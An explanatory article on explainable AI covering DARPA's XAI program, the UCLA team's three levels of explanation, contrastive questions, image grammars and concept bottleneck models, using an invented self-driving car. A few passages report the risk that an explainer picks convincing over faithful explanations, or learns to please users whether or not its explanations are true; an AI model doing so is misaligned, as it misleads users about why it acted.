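# Multi-level explanations in explainable AI: concepts, causes and reasons for decisions

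## Three kinds of explanation and where the scheme came from

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who build them, rely on them or answer for them. An output may be a label on an image, a recommendation to an analyst, or a movement of a robot or a car. When a system both perceives and acts, someone who asks "why?" may want to know how it recognised something, what would have happened if something had been different, or why it chose one action over the others. Between 2017 and 2021, a team led from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built an explanation system around these three questions, in a program run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

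### Learned systems and why they are opaque

Developers of a learned system write a learning procedure and feed it examples, rather than writing out the system's behaviour rule by rule. The procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples well enough. For an image classifier, the examples are labelled pictures. A driving system may instead learn by trial and error in a simulator, with a numerical reward for good driving (reinforcement learning). Either way, the result is a function that takes an input and returns a label or an action. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update on the DARPA program, illustrated the user's position with a photograph of a cat, for which the system returns only the words "This is a cat" and a probability of 0.93.

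Early AI systems mostly performed logical inference. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, point out that such a system could supply a trace of its inference steps as raw material for an explanation. The explanations were often poor, since a summary of a program's inner workings does not necessarily help anyone understand it. The systems also worked poorly in the real world.

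A deep neural network produces no trace of that kind. It consists of layers of simple computing units, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Early layers respond to simple shapes and later ones to more complex structures, but nobody has assigned a meaning to any particular unit. UCLA slides that accompany a later copy of Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describe a many-to-many mapping, in which one unit may respond to birds, dogs and horses, and each of those categories activates many units. Listing the active units therefore doesn't give the reasons for a decision. Even a developer who can print every number in the network faces this problem, so it isn't caused by secrecy. Song-Chun Zhu, who went on to lead the UCLA team, told the student newspaper Daily Bruin in 2016 that current machine learning was "very much like a black box".

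### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

One response, called post-hoc explanation, is to leave the model as it is and apply a separate method to it afterwards. *X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the UCLA-led team, describes two common forms. Attribution methods produce saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to a classification. LIME approximates the model near one input. It varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a much simpler model to those results, which the user reads instead of the original model.

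The alternative is to build a model whose computation a person can follow. The standard example is a small decision tree, which applies a sequence of tests to the input. The path through the tree is both the computation and the explanation.

Post-hoc methods are convenient because they work on systems already in use, but the explanation is separate from the system and may not match it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what produced the output. LIME's simple model might match the classifier closely around one photograph and mislead a user badly about the next. A readable model avoids this problem in principle, but its developers must accept a restricted form of model, which may be less accurate.

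How much performance a model must give up to be explainable is less certain than it may appear. DARPA's presentations of the program feature a graph that places deep learning high on performance and low on explainability, with decision trees at the opposite corner. Gunning and Aha call the graph "notional", meaning it illustrates a supposed tension and plots no measurements. Turek's later slides, *Explainable AI (XAI); Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, include a case from the program in which a technique first developed for explanation raised a bird classifier's accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent. A trade-off may still exist, but this result makes it hard to defend the claim that explainability always reduces performance.

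DARPA funded three strategies, which do not exactly match the two options above. Model induction is post-hoc. It involves experimenting with any model as a black box to infer an approximate, explainable one. "Interpretable models" are readable by construction. Some work on "deep explanation" changes a network during training so that its internal features become easier to explain. Other work under that name trains a second network to generate explanations of the first without identifying the features the first one uses, and is effectively post-hoc.

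### The DARPA program and its users

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, date the plan for the program to 2015. Research ran from May 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted models to be more explainable without a serious loss of performance, and people to understand them, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively.

These people were end users. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, defined an end user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and needs to understand the rationale behind them. In one of the program's two standard cases, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that sifts large amounts of video and text, and must decide which to pursue and which are false alarms. In the other, an operator sends an autonomous vehicle on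 a mission and must decide whether to trust it with the next one. A printout of a network's units would be little help to either of them. Gunning also asked bidders working on autonomous systems to explain high-level decisions that would be meaningful to the user, not low-level motor control.

The briefing listed six questions that such a user would put to a system:

- why it did what it did
- why it did not do something else
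- when it succeeds
- when it fails
- when the user can trust it
- how to correct an error

The first two concern a single decision. The next three concern how the system behaves over many cases, including cases the user has not yet seen, and no explanation of one decision can answer them. DARPA hoped that good explanations of individual decisions would add up to a sound understanding of the whole system. Akula, Liu and colleagues call the desired result justified trust, meaning that a person correctly predicts where the system will succeed and where it will fail.

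Eleven teams developed systems, and each had to supply an explainable model and an interface that gave users its explanations. In a 2016 briefing, Gunning had expected eight to twelve such teams, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. Another team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. In the first phase, which lasted 18 months, the developers chose their own test problems in data analytics (for analysts), autonomy (for operators), or both. Five teams chose only data analytics, three chose only autonomy, and three chose both: UCLA, UC Berkeley, and the company Charles River Analytics.

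Explaining recognition can be largely enough for a team that only classifies images. The UCLA team, which included researchers from Oregon State University and Michigan State University, needed a scheme that covered both seeing and acting. It had to explain what a network of video cameras had picked up, why a simulated robot carried out a household task as it did, and how a car drove in a video-game engine.

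### The UCLA team's three levels

Gunning and Aha describe explanations at three levels. All three draw on a parse graph, the system's single structured interpretation of a scene or task. For example, a parse graph can identify a region of a scene as a person, along with the person's parts and what the person is doing. The system selects this interpretation from an And-Or graph, a larger grammar of possible interpretations.

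The first level of explanation consists of concept compositions. A concept is a property, part or object that people have a word for and that a model can be tested for, such as "torso" or "striped". The system uses a fragment of the parse graph to show how it combined information about a thing from its parts and surroundings, how it settled uncertain points, and how confident it was in the result. A related paper from the team, *Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models* (Akula, Todorovic and colleagues, 2019), gives a sample answer to the question of why an object in a video is a person: "Because I can see the person's head, torso, left arm and right arm".

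The second level is causal and counterfactual reasoning. The system extracts a causal diagram, which shows what depends on what, from the parse graph and uses it to predict what would have happened if it had taken certain alternative actions. For a robot that pushed a door, that might mean predicting what a pull would have done. Gunning and Aha mention only alternative actions, but users can also ask about changes in the scene or the evidence. Akula, Todorovic and colleagues include such questions, for example "What if the person is not sitting?" In this wider sense, a counterfactual explanation describes what the outcome would have been if a particular action or fact had been different.

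Gunning and Aha say little about the third level, utility explanations, beyond that they "explain why the system made certain decisions". The word "utility" comes from decision theory, where it means how good or bad an outcome is by the decision-maker's own standards, so such an explanation presumably accounts for a choice by what the system stood to gain and lose. This is slightly less clear in their summary table, which describes "X-Utility" as "priority and loss for explanations". That sounds like a way of ranking explanations, not justifying actions. "Decision rationale" is a less ambiguous name for the third kind of explanation, which explains why the system preferred one action to others in terms of goals, costs and risks.

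Each of the three kinds of explanation can be useful to a user on its own, although the word "level" suggests that each depends on the one below. A person may want the third without any interest in the first. The three are still technically related, since the causal diagrams come from the same parse graphs as the concept compositions.

### The performer and the explainer

The team also divided the system into a performer, which does the task, and an explainer, which answers questions about what the performer did. The performer takes in images or other data and produces a parse graph, which in robotics and driving also contains the plan of action. The explainer works out what the user wants to know, finds the relevant part of the parse graph and replies, over several turns of conversation if necessary. Working out what the user wants to know is harder than it looks, because similar questions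 can call for different answers. Akula, Todorovic and colleagues found this with "Why is the person sitting?" and "Why is the person sitting and not standing?", which they count as two of their ten types of question.

Because the explainer reads the same parse graph that the performer produced, the design belongs with the models that are readable by construction, but only down to a certain depth. The parse graph rests on features from deep neural networks. When a user asks why the system detected a given thing, the reply may be only that its detection score was the highest. That is true but not very informative, because the score itself comes from an opaque network.

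The split brings another risk because it gives the explainer its own goal. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Effective Representation to Capture Collaboration Behaviors between Explainer and User*, say that the explainer uses the performer's evidence to generate the "most acceptable and convincing explanation". An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. If the explainer can choose which evidence to present, the evidence that persuades the user may not be the evidence that most influenced the performer.

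### One stop, explained three ways

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A car nears a crossing. Its detectors, which are neural networks, report a head and a torso beside a parked van. From that report and the rest of the scene the car computes p, the probability that a pedestrian will step out in front of it. A simple rule then fixes what it does:

- if p is above 0.65, the car stops
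- if p lies between about 0.011 and 0.65, it slows down
- if p is lower still, it keeps its speed

On this occasion p comes out above 0.65 and the car stops. A passenger asks why.

A concept composition would state that the car recognised a pedestrian because it detected a head above a torso, next to a parked van at a crossing. From this, the passenger learns what the car identified and on what evidence, but not why it stopped. Another car could recognise the same pedestrian from the same parts and only slow down, because its rule sets the upper threshold higher. The passenger also doesn't learn whether the car would have driven on if it had detected only the torso.

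A counterfactual explanation would be that the car would not have stopped if the detectors had reported neither a head nor a torso. From this, the passenger learns that those two detections made the difference. But the same explanation would be true of a crude system that brakes for any head-and-torso shape and has no concept of a person, so it reveals little about how the recognition came about. It also doesn't show whether stopping was a sensible response.

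The decision rationale, unlike the previous explanations, gives a reason for stopping. The car stopped because a pedestrian was likely to step out, slowing down would have left too great a risk of hitting them, and avoiding that risk justified a short delay. This also explains why the threshold for slowing down is so low, since even a slim chance of hitting someone outweighs the loss of a few seconds. But the rationale takes p as given, so it would sound just as reasonable if the "pedestrian" were a coat on a hook. It implies one counterfactual, that the car would not have stopped if p had been low enough, but it doesn't show what in the street would have lowered p.

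The car also shows that a single system can be readable in some parts and opaque in others. Anyone can read its stopping rule, but explaining what its opaque detectors found requires either a post-hoc method or a recogniser that works through named parts from the start.

Which explanation the passenger needs depends on what, if anything, went wrong. If the head and torso belonged to an advertisement painted on the side of the van, the rationale for stopping is sound but unhelpful, and only the explanation of the recognition reveals the mistake. If a real person was standing with their back to the road, chatting to the van's driver, the car recognised a pedestrian correctly but went wrong in inferring that they were likely to step out. It would help the passenger to ask whether the car would still have stopped if the person had been facing the road, and to learn that the direction made no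 difference to p. A passenger who accepts both the recognition and the prediction may still think that cars in general stop too readily. That is a disagreement about how much delay a given risk justifies, which only the rationale covers.

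## Choosing which explanation to give

When the passenger asks why the car stopped, the word "why" doesn't show whether they want a concept composition, a counterfactual explanation or a decision rationale. Whoever designs the explainer needs a way of choosing. Research on how people explain things to each other supports roughly this procedure:

1. Identify who is asking.
2. Find out what they will do with the answer.
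3. Work out what they already know.
4. Find the contrast in the question, meaning what they expected instead.
5. Pick the level at which the actual case differs from the expected one.
6. Give as much detail as their purpose requires.

Much of the support comes from Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thought that most researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

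### The contrast in the question

According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. He calls what happened the fact (P) and what the person expected the foil (Q), terms he borrows from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The full question is "Why P rather than Q?", although people often leave Q unsaid.

The same question can have different foils. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The reply "Because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action equally well.

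"Because there was a pedestrian at the crossing" is a reasonable answer when a passenger asks why the car stopped instead of keeping its speed. It doesn't explain why the car stopped instead of slowing down, since a pedestrian is also a reason to slow down. Lipton's rule is that an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Here, the car stopped rather than slowed down because p, the probability of the pedestrian stepping out, was above 0.65.

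A contrast also makes the explainer's job easier, because the explanation doesn't have to list everything that contributed to the decision. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it only has to mention the eight legs, since beetles have six. Flies and beetles both have six legs, so to explain "fly" rather than "beetle" it would mention the number of eyes.

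Most philosophers and psychologists who study explanation believe that all why-questions are contrastive, according to *Explainable AI* (2017). Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They argue that some people just want to know how a fact came about, usually from curiosity, and need an unbroken causal chain. They also distinguish three kinds of contrast. A passenger might ask why the car stopped rather than slowed down, why it stopped when the car in the next lane drove on, or why it stopped today when it passed the same van yesterday. The explainer has to compare two possible actions in the first case, two cars in the second, and two days in the third.

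If the passenger doesn't state a foil, the explainer can ask for one or guess. Lipton showed that if the foil is simply "not stopping", a proper answer has to list every cause of the stop. Miller suggests using the normal case as the foil instead, because people mostly ask about things that surprise them. If cars usually drive past parked vans, the passenger probably wants to know what was unusual about this van.

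A foil is a different outcome. It is easily confused with the "what if" in a counterfactual explanation, which is a different cause whose outcome the explanation states. Foils and counterfactual explanations often go together, but a contrastive question doesn't always call for a counterfactual explanation. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) credits Miller's survey with inspiring much of the work on counterfactual explanations. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) sets out a formal model of contrastive questions and applies it to classification and planning.

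The foil is therefore the best guide to the right level of explanation. Someone who expected the car to recognise something else, such as a coat on a hook, needs a concept composition. Someone who wants to know which detail of the scene determined the outcome needs a counterfactual explanation. Someone who accepts what the car recognised and predicted, but expected it to act differently, needs a decision rationale.

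### Purpose and prior knowledge

What people plan to do with an explanation affects which kind they find good. Miller describes an experiment in which Vasilyeva and colleagues asked some participants to assess what caused certain traits in living things, some to sort organisms into groups, and others to work out what the traits were for. Participants rated explanations higher when the kind of explanation matched their task. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the DARPA program, cites the same work as showing that a learner's goals determine what counts as a good explanation.

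The choice of explanation also depends on whether the action succeeded. In studies that Miller reviews, people explained successful actions mainly by goals, so "Fred was hungry" was a better explanation of his trip to a restaurant than "Fred had money in his pocket". For failures, they gave more weight to whatever got in the way, such as not having enough money for a coffee. Lombrozo suggests this is because people don't intend to fail, so a goal can't explain a failure. If the same holds for machines, a passenger will want a decision rationale when the car makes a sensible stop, but will want to know what went wrong if it stops for a picture painted on a van. These experiments were about people, though, and applying them to machines relies on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people expect artificial agents to explain themselves as humans do.

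An explainer can leave out what the listener already knows. Faulty seals are a better explanation for the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, even though the oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals were only a likely one. Everyone already knows about the oxygen, and it is present at every launch. Mueller and colleagues point out that explaining something listeners already understand may make them think they have misunderstood it.

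For the same reason, an exact answer may not satisfy anyone. "Because p was above 0.65" explains precisely why the car stopped, but Miller finds that people want causes, not statistics. He gives the example of a student who asks why they got 50 percent in an exam and is told that most of the class did too. A passenger would similarly want to know what made the car expect someone to step out.

Fitting an explanation to its audience can go too far. Miller says that when the aim is to build trust, a more convincing explanation might sometimes be better than a more likely one. In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) warn that a system that learns from users' approval may learn to give explanations that please them, whether or not they are true. It is safer to use the audience only to choose among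 the causes that actually produced the decision.

### How much detail people want

People usually explain an event with one or two causes, though even a short story can contain far more than they want to hear. Miller mentions a story about a fatal car accident. It is only a few paragraphs long, but its causal diagram has over 20 events and 30 causes.

Some experiments suggest that people prefer simpler explanations. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to a combination of three causes: she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had caught a stomach virus. Lombrozo suspected that participants thought three separate causes were less likely than one. In a similar experiment with diseases, she told some participants how common each disease was. Their preference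 for a single cause weakened, but they still chose the combination only when it was considerably more likely.

*Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews several other studies that found the opposite. In one, Zemla and colleagues collected ratings of real explanations from websites such as Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five", and longer explanations with more causal mechanisms got higher ratings. Lim and Oppenheimer found that satisfaction rose with the complexity of the explanation, and rose faster when the event itself was complicated.

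Part of the conflict probably comes from two meanings of "simple". In Cheryl's case, the choice is between rival diagnoses, one of which requires three coincidences. The website explanations differ in how much detail they give about how something works. Someone could consistently prefer an explanation with few separate causes and also want a full account of how those causes led to the result.

Blom and colleagues also ran their own study with a logic-based system that can, for example, infer from ship movements and reports that a vessel is fishing illegally. The system records every step of its reasoning. They wrote three rules that each delete one type of information, and applied them in turn to produce shorter and shorter explanations. They then showed explanations of maritime patrol and weather prediction examples to 123 online participants and five industry experts.

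Participants generally preferred the more complex explanations, but not the complete record, which needed at least one rule to remove low-level logical steps. They cared most about coherence, or whether the causes fitted together. Common knowledge and unnecessary background lowered their ratings, but the researchers found no general rule for when to remove such information. The five experts didn't need the background, but that is too small a group to show much about experts in general. Blom and colleagues conclude that the type of information matters more than the amount.

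Ratings of this kind are a weak guide to whether an explanation's content is good. In experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues, which the same review describes, people preferred more detail even when it had nothing to do with the cause. Miller also reports a study in which Kulesza and colleagues varied the accuracy and completeness of explanations for song recommendations. Complete but partly inaccurate explanations improved participants' understanding of the system more than accurate but incomplete ones, but they reduced trust. The researchers advised giving accurate and complete explanations without overwhelming the user, though these goals are hard to meet together.

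A layered explanation is one way to manage this. The car could start with a sentence that links the person, the van and the risk, but leaves out how it combined the detections. Passengers could then ask for more detail. Miller expects regular users to need fewer explanations as they learn how a system behaves, so a car that explained every stop unprompted would soon become annoying.

### Four people ask about the same stop

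Dazeley and colleagues mention a working group of the IEEE, an engineering standards body, that treats users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the wider public as separate audiences for autonomous systems. If another driver ran into the back of the stopped car, an investigator and a regulator would take an interest, as well as the passenger and the developer.

| Asker | Question | Level | Form of answer |
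|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger, deciding whether to trust the car | Why did it stop rather than slow down? | Decision rationale | One spoken sentence: someone seemed likely to step out, and slowing down would have left too great a risk |
| Developer, looking for a fault | Why did it recognise a pedestrian rather than an object by the van? | Concept composition | The camera image with the head and torso marked, the detection scores, and how the system combined them with the surroundings |
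| Accident investigator, establishing what led to the collision | Would it have stopped if the detectors had missed the head? | Counterfactual explanation | A replay of the recorded scene with one detection removed, and everything else unchanged |
| Regulator, deciding whether the model is acceptable | Why does it stop at this risk when other cars only slow down? | Decision rationale | The thresholds of 0.65 and 0.011, the costs behind them, and records of stops and collisions over many journeys |

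The passenger and the regulator need the same level of explanation but very different answers. The regulator wants to know whether a rule works well in general, which an account of a single stop for one pedestrian cannot show. A table of collision records would be more helpful to the regulator, but it would be useless to most passengers.

A person's job gives only an initial indication of which explanation they need. In an imaginary conversation that Miller wrote for his insect classifier, a person asks why the program labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle". They then ask how it counted the legs, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why it didn't choose "octopus". The last answer is that the program only classifies arthropods, which is a fact about its purpose and not about the picture. A car passenger could similarly move from asking about the reasons for the car's decision to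 asking what its sensors detected, so an explainer that chose the level of explanation by job title alone would soon give the wrong kind of answer.

### Other schemes of levels

Other researchers also divide explanations into levels, but they don't all divide the same thing. Dazeley and colleagues go by how much of an agent's beliefs, motives and social expectations an explanation includes. They adapted their scheme from research on animal behaviour, where a monkey's alarm call may be an automatic reaction to a snake or may involve beliefs and desires. It has four levels:

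- reactive, covering the agent's response to its immediate inputs
- disposition, which adds its own goals and beliefs
- social, which adds what it believes others have in mind
- cultural, which adds what it believes others expect of it

In one example of a social explanation, a car slows down because a pedestrian "appeared intent on crossing". In a cultural explanation, the car doesn't slow down, because it has right of way and assumes that the pedestrian expects it to continue. A reflective explanation sits alongside all four levels and describes how the system produced the explanation itself.

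This scheme separates social influences on a decision from the system's own goals, a distinction that the UCLA team's three levels can obscure. The stopped car's p is a prediction about what another person will do, so Dazeley and colleagues would treat its influence on the decision as social. However, their reactive level covers both what the system recognised and whether a different input would have changed the decision. Counterfactual questions also arise at their higher levels, for instance when a poker player asks how the system would have responded to a larger raise.

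*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) sorts systems into five levels by their features. Level 0 systems have no explicit representation of an explanation. Level 1 adds one, level 2 adds alternative explanations, level 3 adds knowledge of the person asking, and level 4 adds interaction. The paper compares these levels with those of driving automation. The levels do not specify what the explanations are about, so a level 4 system might offer only concept compositions.

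*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) divides explanations into three levels by stakeholder. The first uses algorithms and domain knowledge to keep the explanation faithful to the model. The second draws on human expertise by letting users help shape the explanation. The third, "social explainability", puts the explanation into plain language for non-experts, possibly with a large language model. "Social" refers here to the audience, not to the content of the explanation as it does for Dazeley and colleagues. If the language model adds or drops a cause, the plain-language version could lose the faithfulness the first level was meant to secure.

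*A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) divides explanations into three levels, each with its own vocabulary and audience. It deals with agents whose programs explicitly represent beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). The implementation level describes events in terms of the programming language, for developers. The design level uses beliefs, goals and intentions, for designers, and the domain level uses the terms of the application, for end users. The system logs events as the agent runs, translates them into higher-level events, and links each one to its cause. At the design level, for example, a new goal explains a new intention, which explains an action. The prototype covers only the first two levels and leaves the domain level to future work.

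### Whether the levels form a ladder

In some of these schemes, higher levels build on lower ones. Yan and colleagues' software constructs higher events from lower ones, but users can ask for an explanation at any level. Dazeley and colleagues also build up from the reactive level but let people start from the top. They say only that a disposition explanation will "usually" draw on a reactive one.

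The order of the levels is less convincing in the scheme of Atakishiyev and colleagues. They present its features as plausibly independent of each other, and a system that could hold a conversation without knowing anything about the other person wouldn't fit any of their levels. They expect higher-level explanations to do better on some measure, but also warn that adding dialogue or other components doesn't necessarily improve a system.

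When a system produces explanations, some of the UCLA team's levels depend on others. To justify stopping, the car needs to estimate what would have happened if it had only slowed down, and its estimate of p depends on what it recognised. Miller proposes a similar order for questions, based on Pearl and Mackenzie's "Ladder of Causation". He places "what" questions at the bottom, "how" questions above them and "why" questions at the top, because each type requires its own reasoning as well as the reasoning used for the types below. But he groups "what if" questions with "how" questions, so his steps don't match the UCLA levels exactly.

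Miller illustrates Aristotle's four types of cause by asking why a pen contains ink. The pen's material stops the ink leaking out, pens are the kind of thing that contains ink, somebody filled it, and pens are for writing. All four answers are correct, and which is most useful depends on what the person wants to know. The same is true of concept compositions, counterfactual explanations and decision rationales.

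## Explaining what a system recognised: parts and concepts

Engineers who want concept compositions can use either a readable model or a post-hoc method. For a readable model, they build named concepts into the recogniser, so that every result has to pass through them. For a post-hoc method, they train an ordinary network and then search its internal values for concepts. Building concepts in takes more work, because someone has to choose them and usually label thousands of examples. But a concept found by searching a trained network may have had nothing to do with the result.

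### A grammar for images

The UCLA team built its concepts in, using And-Or graphs. Zhu and Mumford (2007), in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, describe an And-Or graph as a grammar for pictures, with three types of node:

- An And-node splits a thing into its parts. In grammar notation, A → B C D.
- An Or-node lists alternatives, of which one applies in a given image: B → E | F.
- A terminal node stands for a patch of the image, where the splitting stops.

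Links between the parts of an And-node record how they relate, for example that a head sits above a torso.

A graph for the invented car might split "person" into head, torso and lower body, and give the lower body two alternatives, "legs visible" and "legs hidden by a vehicle". To interpret a scene, the system chooses one alternative at each Or-node it reaches, which produces a parse graph. For the person beside the van, it would choose "legs hidden by a vehicle". A small grammar can cover many scenes. Three Or-nodes with four alternatives each need only 12 entries but allow 64 combinations. Different objects can also share parts, as cars and trucks share rubber wheels.

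The system chooses between possible parse graphs (pg) by looking for the one with the highest value of

P(image | pg) × P(pg)

The first factor measures how well the parse graph accounts for the image, and the second measures how common such an arrangement is. A parse graph with legs attached to a head might fit the pixels quite well but still score poorly overall, because its second factor is tiny.

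*Mining Deep And-Or Object Structures via Cost-Sensitive Question-Answer-Based Active Annotations* (2017) describes the search from the top of the graph down. At an Or-node, the program selects one alternative. At an And-node, it selects the highest-scoring combination of image regions for the parts. The finished parse graph records all these selections, and an explainer can cite them.

Zhu and Mumford recount that researchers worked on image grammars in the 1960s and 1970s but couldn't reliably get from raw pixels to symbols such as "wheel". Deep networks can now supply those low-level detections, but this makes the grammar's bottom layer opaque. Training was another obstacle. *Towards a Unified Compositional Model for Visual Pattern Modeling* shows that inference in one kind of And-Or graph is equivalent to running a feed-forward neural network, so back-propagation, the standard training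 method for networks, can learn all the graph's parameters. The paper describes the model as fully interpretable but tests it on handwritten digits, which are far simpler than street scenes.

### Alpha, beta and gamma

A system can arrive at a node of the graph by three routes. Akula and colleagues illustrate them with body parts:

- The alpha route detects a part directly from image features and ignores the surroundings.
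- The beta route works upwards from smaller parts. Having found a right arm, a torso and a left arm, the system infers an upper body.
- The gamma route works downwards from a larger whole. Having found the outline of a lower body, the system infers a right leg.

The beta route still works when something hides part of the object, and the gamma route works well for objects at unusual sizes. *A Numerical Study of the Bottom-Up and Top-Down Inference Processes* (2011) reports experiments that trained each route with the other two blocked. Direct detection worked better for a whole face than for its separate features. Building up from smaller pieces worked much better than direct detection for rectangles and line junctions. Combining all three routes gave the best results.

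An explanation should show which route the system took. In Zhu and Mumford's kitchen scene, the system first finds four rectangles directly. These trigger grammar rules for larger structures, which predict further rectangles, including some that the system could not find directly because other objects hide them or the image is too poor. If a user then asks why the system recognised the larger structure, the predicted rectangles are a bad reason, because the system predicted them from that structure.

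The same can happen when a system recognises people. The UCLA team's sample answer, which cites a person's head, torso and two arms, is only accurate if the system detected all four parts. If it found a head, inferred a person and then filled in the torso from the person, the torso adds no evidence. An explainer that reads the parse graph can avoid this mistake only if the graph records how the system arrived at each part.

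### How two detections become a probability

The invented car uses a bare version of the beta route. It combines a head and a torso into p, the probability that a pedestrian will step out. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. Each detection changes the odds by a multiplier:

odds after = odds before × P(detection | someone will step out) / P(detection | nobody will)

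Before any detections, the rest of the scene gives p = 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. A head detection is nine times as likely when someone is about to step out as when nobody is, so it raises the odds to 1 to 1 and p to 0.5. A torso detection multiplies the odds by 4, which raises them to 4 to 1 and p to 0.8. The car stops because p is now above 0.65.

This gives the passenger a fuller concept composition than "I saw a head and a torso", because it shows how much each part contributed. But the amount each part adds to p depends on the order in which the car counts them. In the order above, the head adds 0.4 and the torso 0.3. If the car counts the torso first, p rises from 0.1 to about 0.31, so the torso seems to add only 0.21, and the head then raises p to 0.8. The multipliers are 9 and 4 in either order, so they are safer to report.

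Multiplying by 9 and then by 4 also assumes that the two detectors are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether someone is about to step out, one detector firing doesn't change the probability that the other fires. This is doubtful here, because an advertisement on the side of the van that shows a person's head and torso will set off both detectors. The detectors may also rely on the same features in the same network, and share its errors.

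Suppose the torso detector fires every time the head detector does. Once the car has found a head, the torso then tells it nothing new, and the correct second multiplier is 1. In less extreme cases the multiplier lies somewhere between 1 and 4:

| Torso multiplier once the car has found a head | Correct value of p | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent detectors) | 0.80 | Stop |
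| 2 | 0.67 | Stop, but only just |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | Slow down |
| 1 (torso adds nothing) | 0.50 | Slow down |

The car that assumes independence reports 0.8 in every row. When the multiplier is below about 1.86, it also takes the wrong action by its own rule. Its explanation would look equally convincing each time, because it lists two pieces of evidence and the passenger can't tell that the second adds little to the first.

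Engineers can check for this by comparing how often both detectors fire when someone steps out with how often both fire when nobody does. If the detections were independent, the combined multiplier would be 36. A measured multiplier much closer to 9 would mean that the torso detection mostly repeats the evidence from the head detection.

### Concept bottlenecks

An And-Or graph requires a grammar. A concept bottleneck model needs only a list of concepts. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it, such a model has two stages. The first maps the input x to predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). The second maps the concepts to a label, ŷ = f(ĉ). In probabilities, following Barbiero (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, this is

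P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | C) × P(C | X)

where the sum runs over the possible combinations of concepts. The label depends on the image only through the concepts, at least in theory.

A person can therefore check and correct the concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, give the example of a model that predicts skin cancer from features such as dots and streaks. If the model reports dots on unmarked skin, a doctor can set "dots" to 0, and the second stage recalculates the prediction. They point out that the same design underlies newer systems in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions about an input and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

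Barbiero notes that correcting a concept changes nothing if the second stage gives it a weight of zero. This is useful for the user to know, because it means the concept was displayed but wasn't a reason for the result.

The second stage can also be hard to follow, even when the concepts have names. Barbiero imagines a car that brakes unless the light is green, and also brakes for an ambulance. With two concepts, a four-row table contains its whole behaviour. With n yes-or-no concepts the table has 2ⁿ rows, so 20 concepts need more than a million. One remedy he describes uses a network to choose a logical rule from a rulebook, then applies that rule openly to the concepts. For the rule "not A and B", with probabilities of 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, the answer is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Since the rulebook is finite, an engineer can check that a safety property holds whichever rule the network chooses.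 But the network's choice of rule is still unexplained, and multiplying 0.8 by 0.9 treats A and B as independent, as the car does with its head and torso.

Errors in detecting concepts can also add up. In one test problem that Skirzyński and colleagues built, a model must decide whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid. The problem has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a grid is valid only if all 27 are true. If each concept detector is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the model will reject about 24 percent of valid grids. At an error rate of 5 percent, it will reject about 75 percent. A model with many accurate concept detectors can therefore still make a bad decision, although a person can check the list of concepts to look for the mistake.

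Skirzyński and colleagues turned to artificial data because real data with concept labels is scarce and often poor. They reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape. Some labels are wrong, missing or subjective, so when a model does badly on such data, researchers can't easily tell whether the model or the labels are at fault. It is also unclear who would benefit from correcting a concept in a bird picture.

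### Information that leaks through the concepts

A concept bottleneck is meant to pass only the named concepts to the second stage. In practice, other information often leaks through, because a concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Suppose the car had a bottleneck whose torso score was 0.96 for people near the kerb and 0.91 for people further back. A reader would take both scores to mean "torso present", but the second stage could use the difference to predict who will step out. The explanation would then attribute the prediction to the torso when it actually depended on the person's position.

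Ordinary training can encourage this because it rewards correct final labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to predict whether someone is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The score may still measure youth accurately, so checking the concepts' accuracy won't necessarily reveal the problem.

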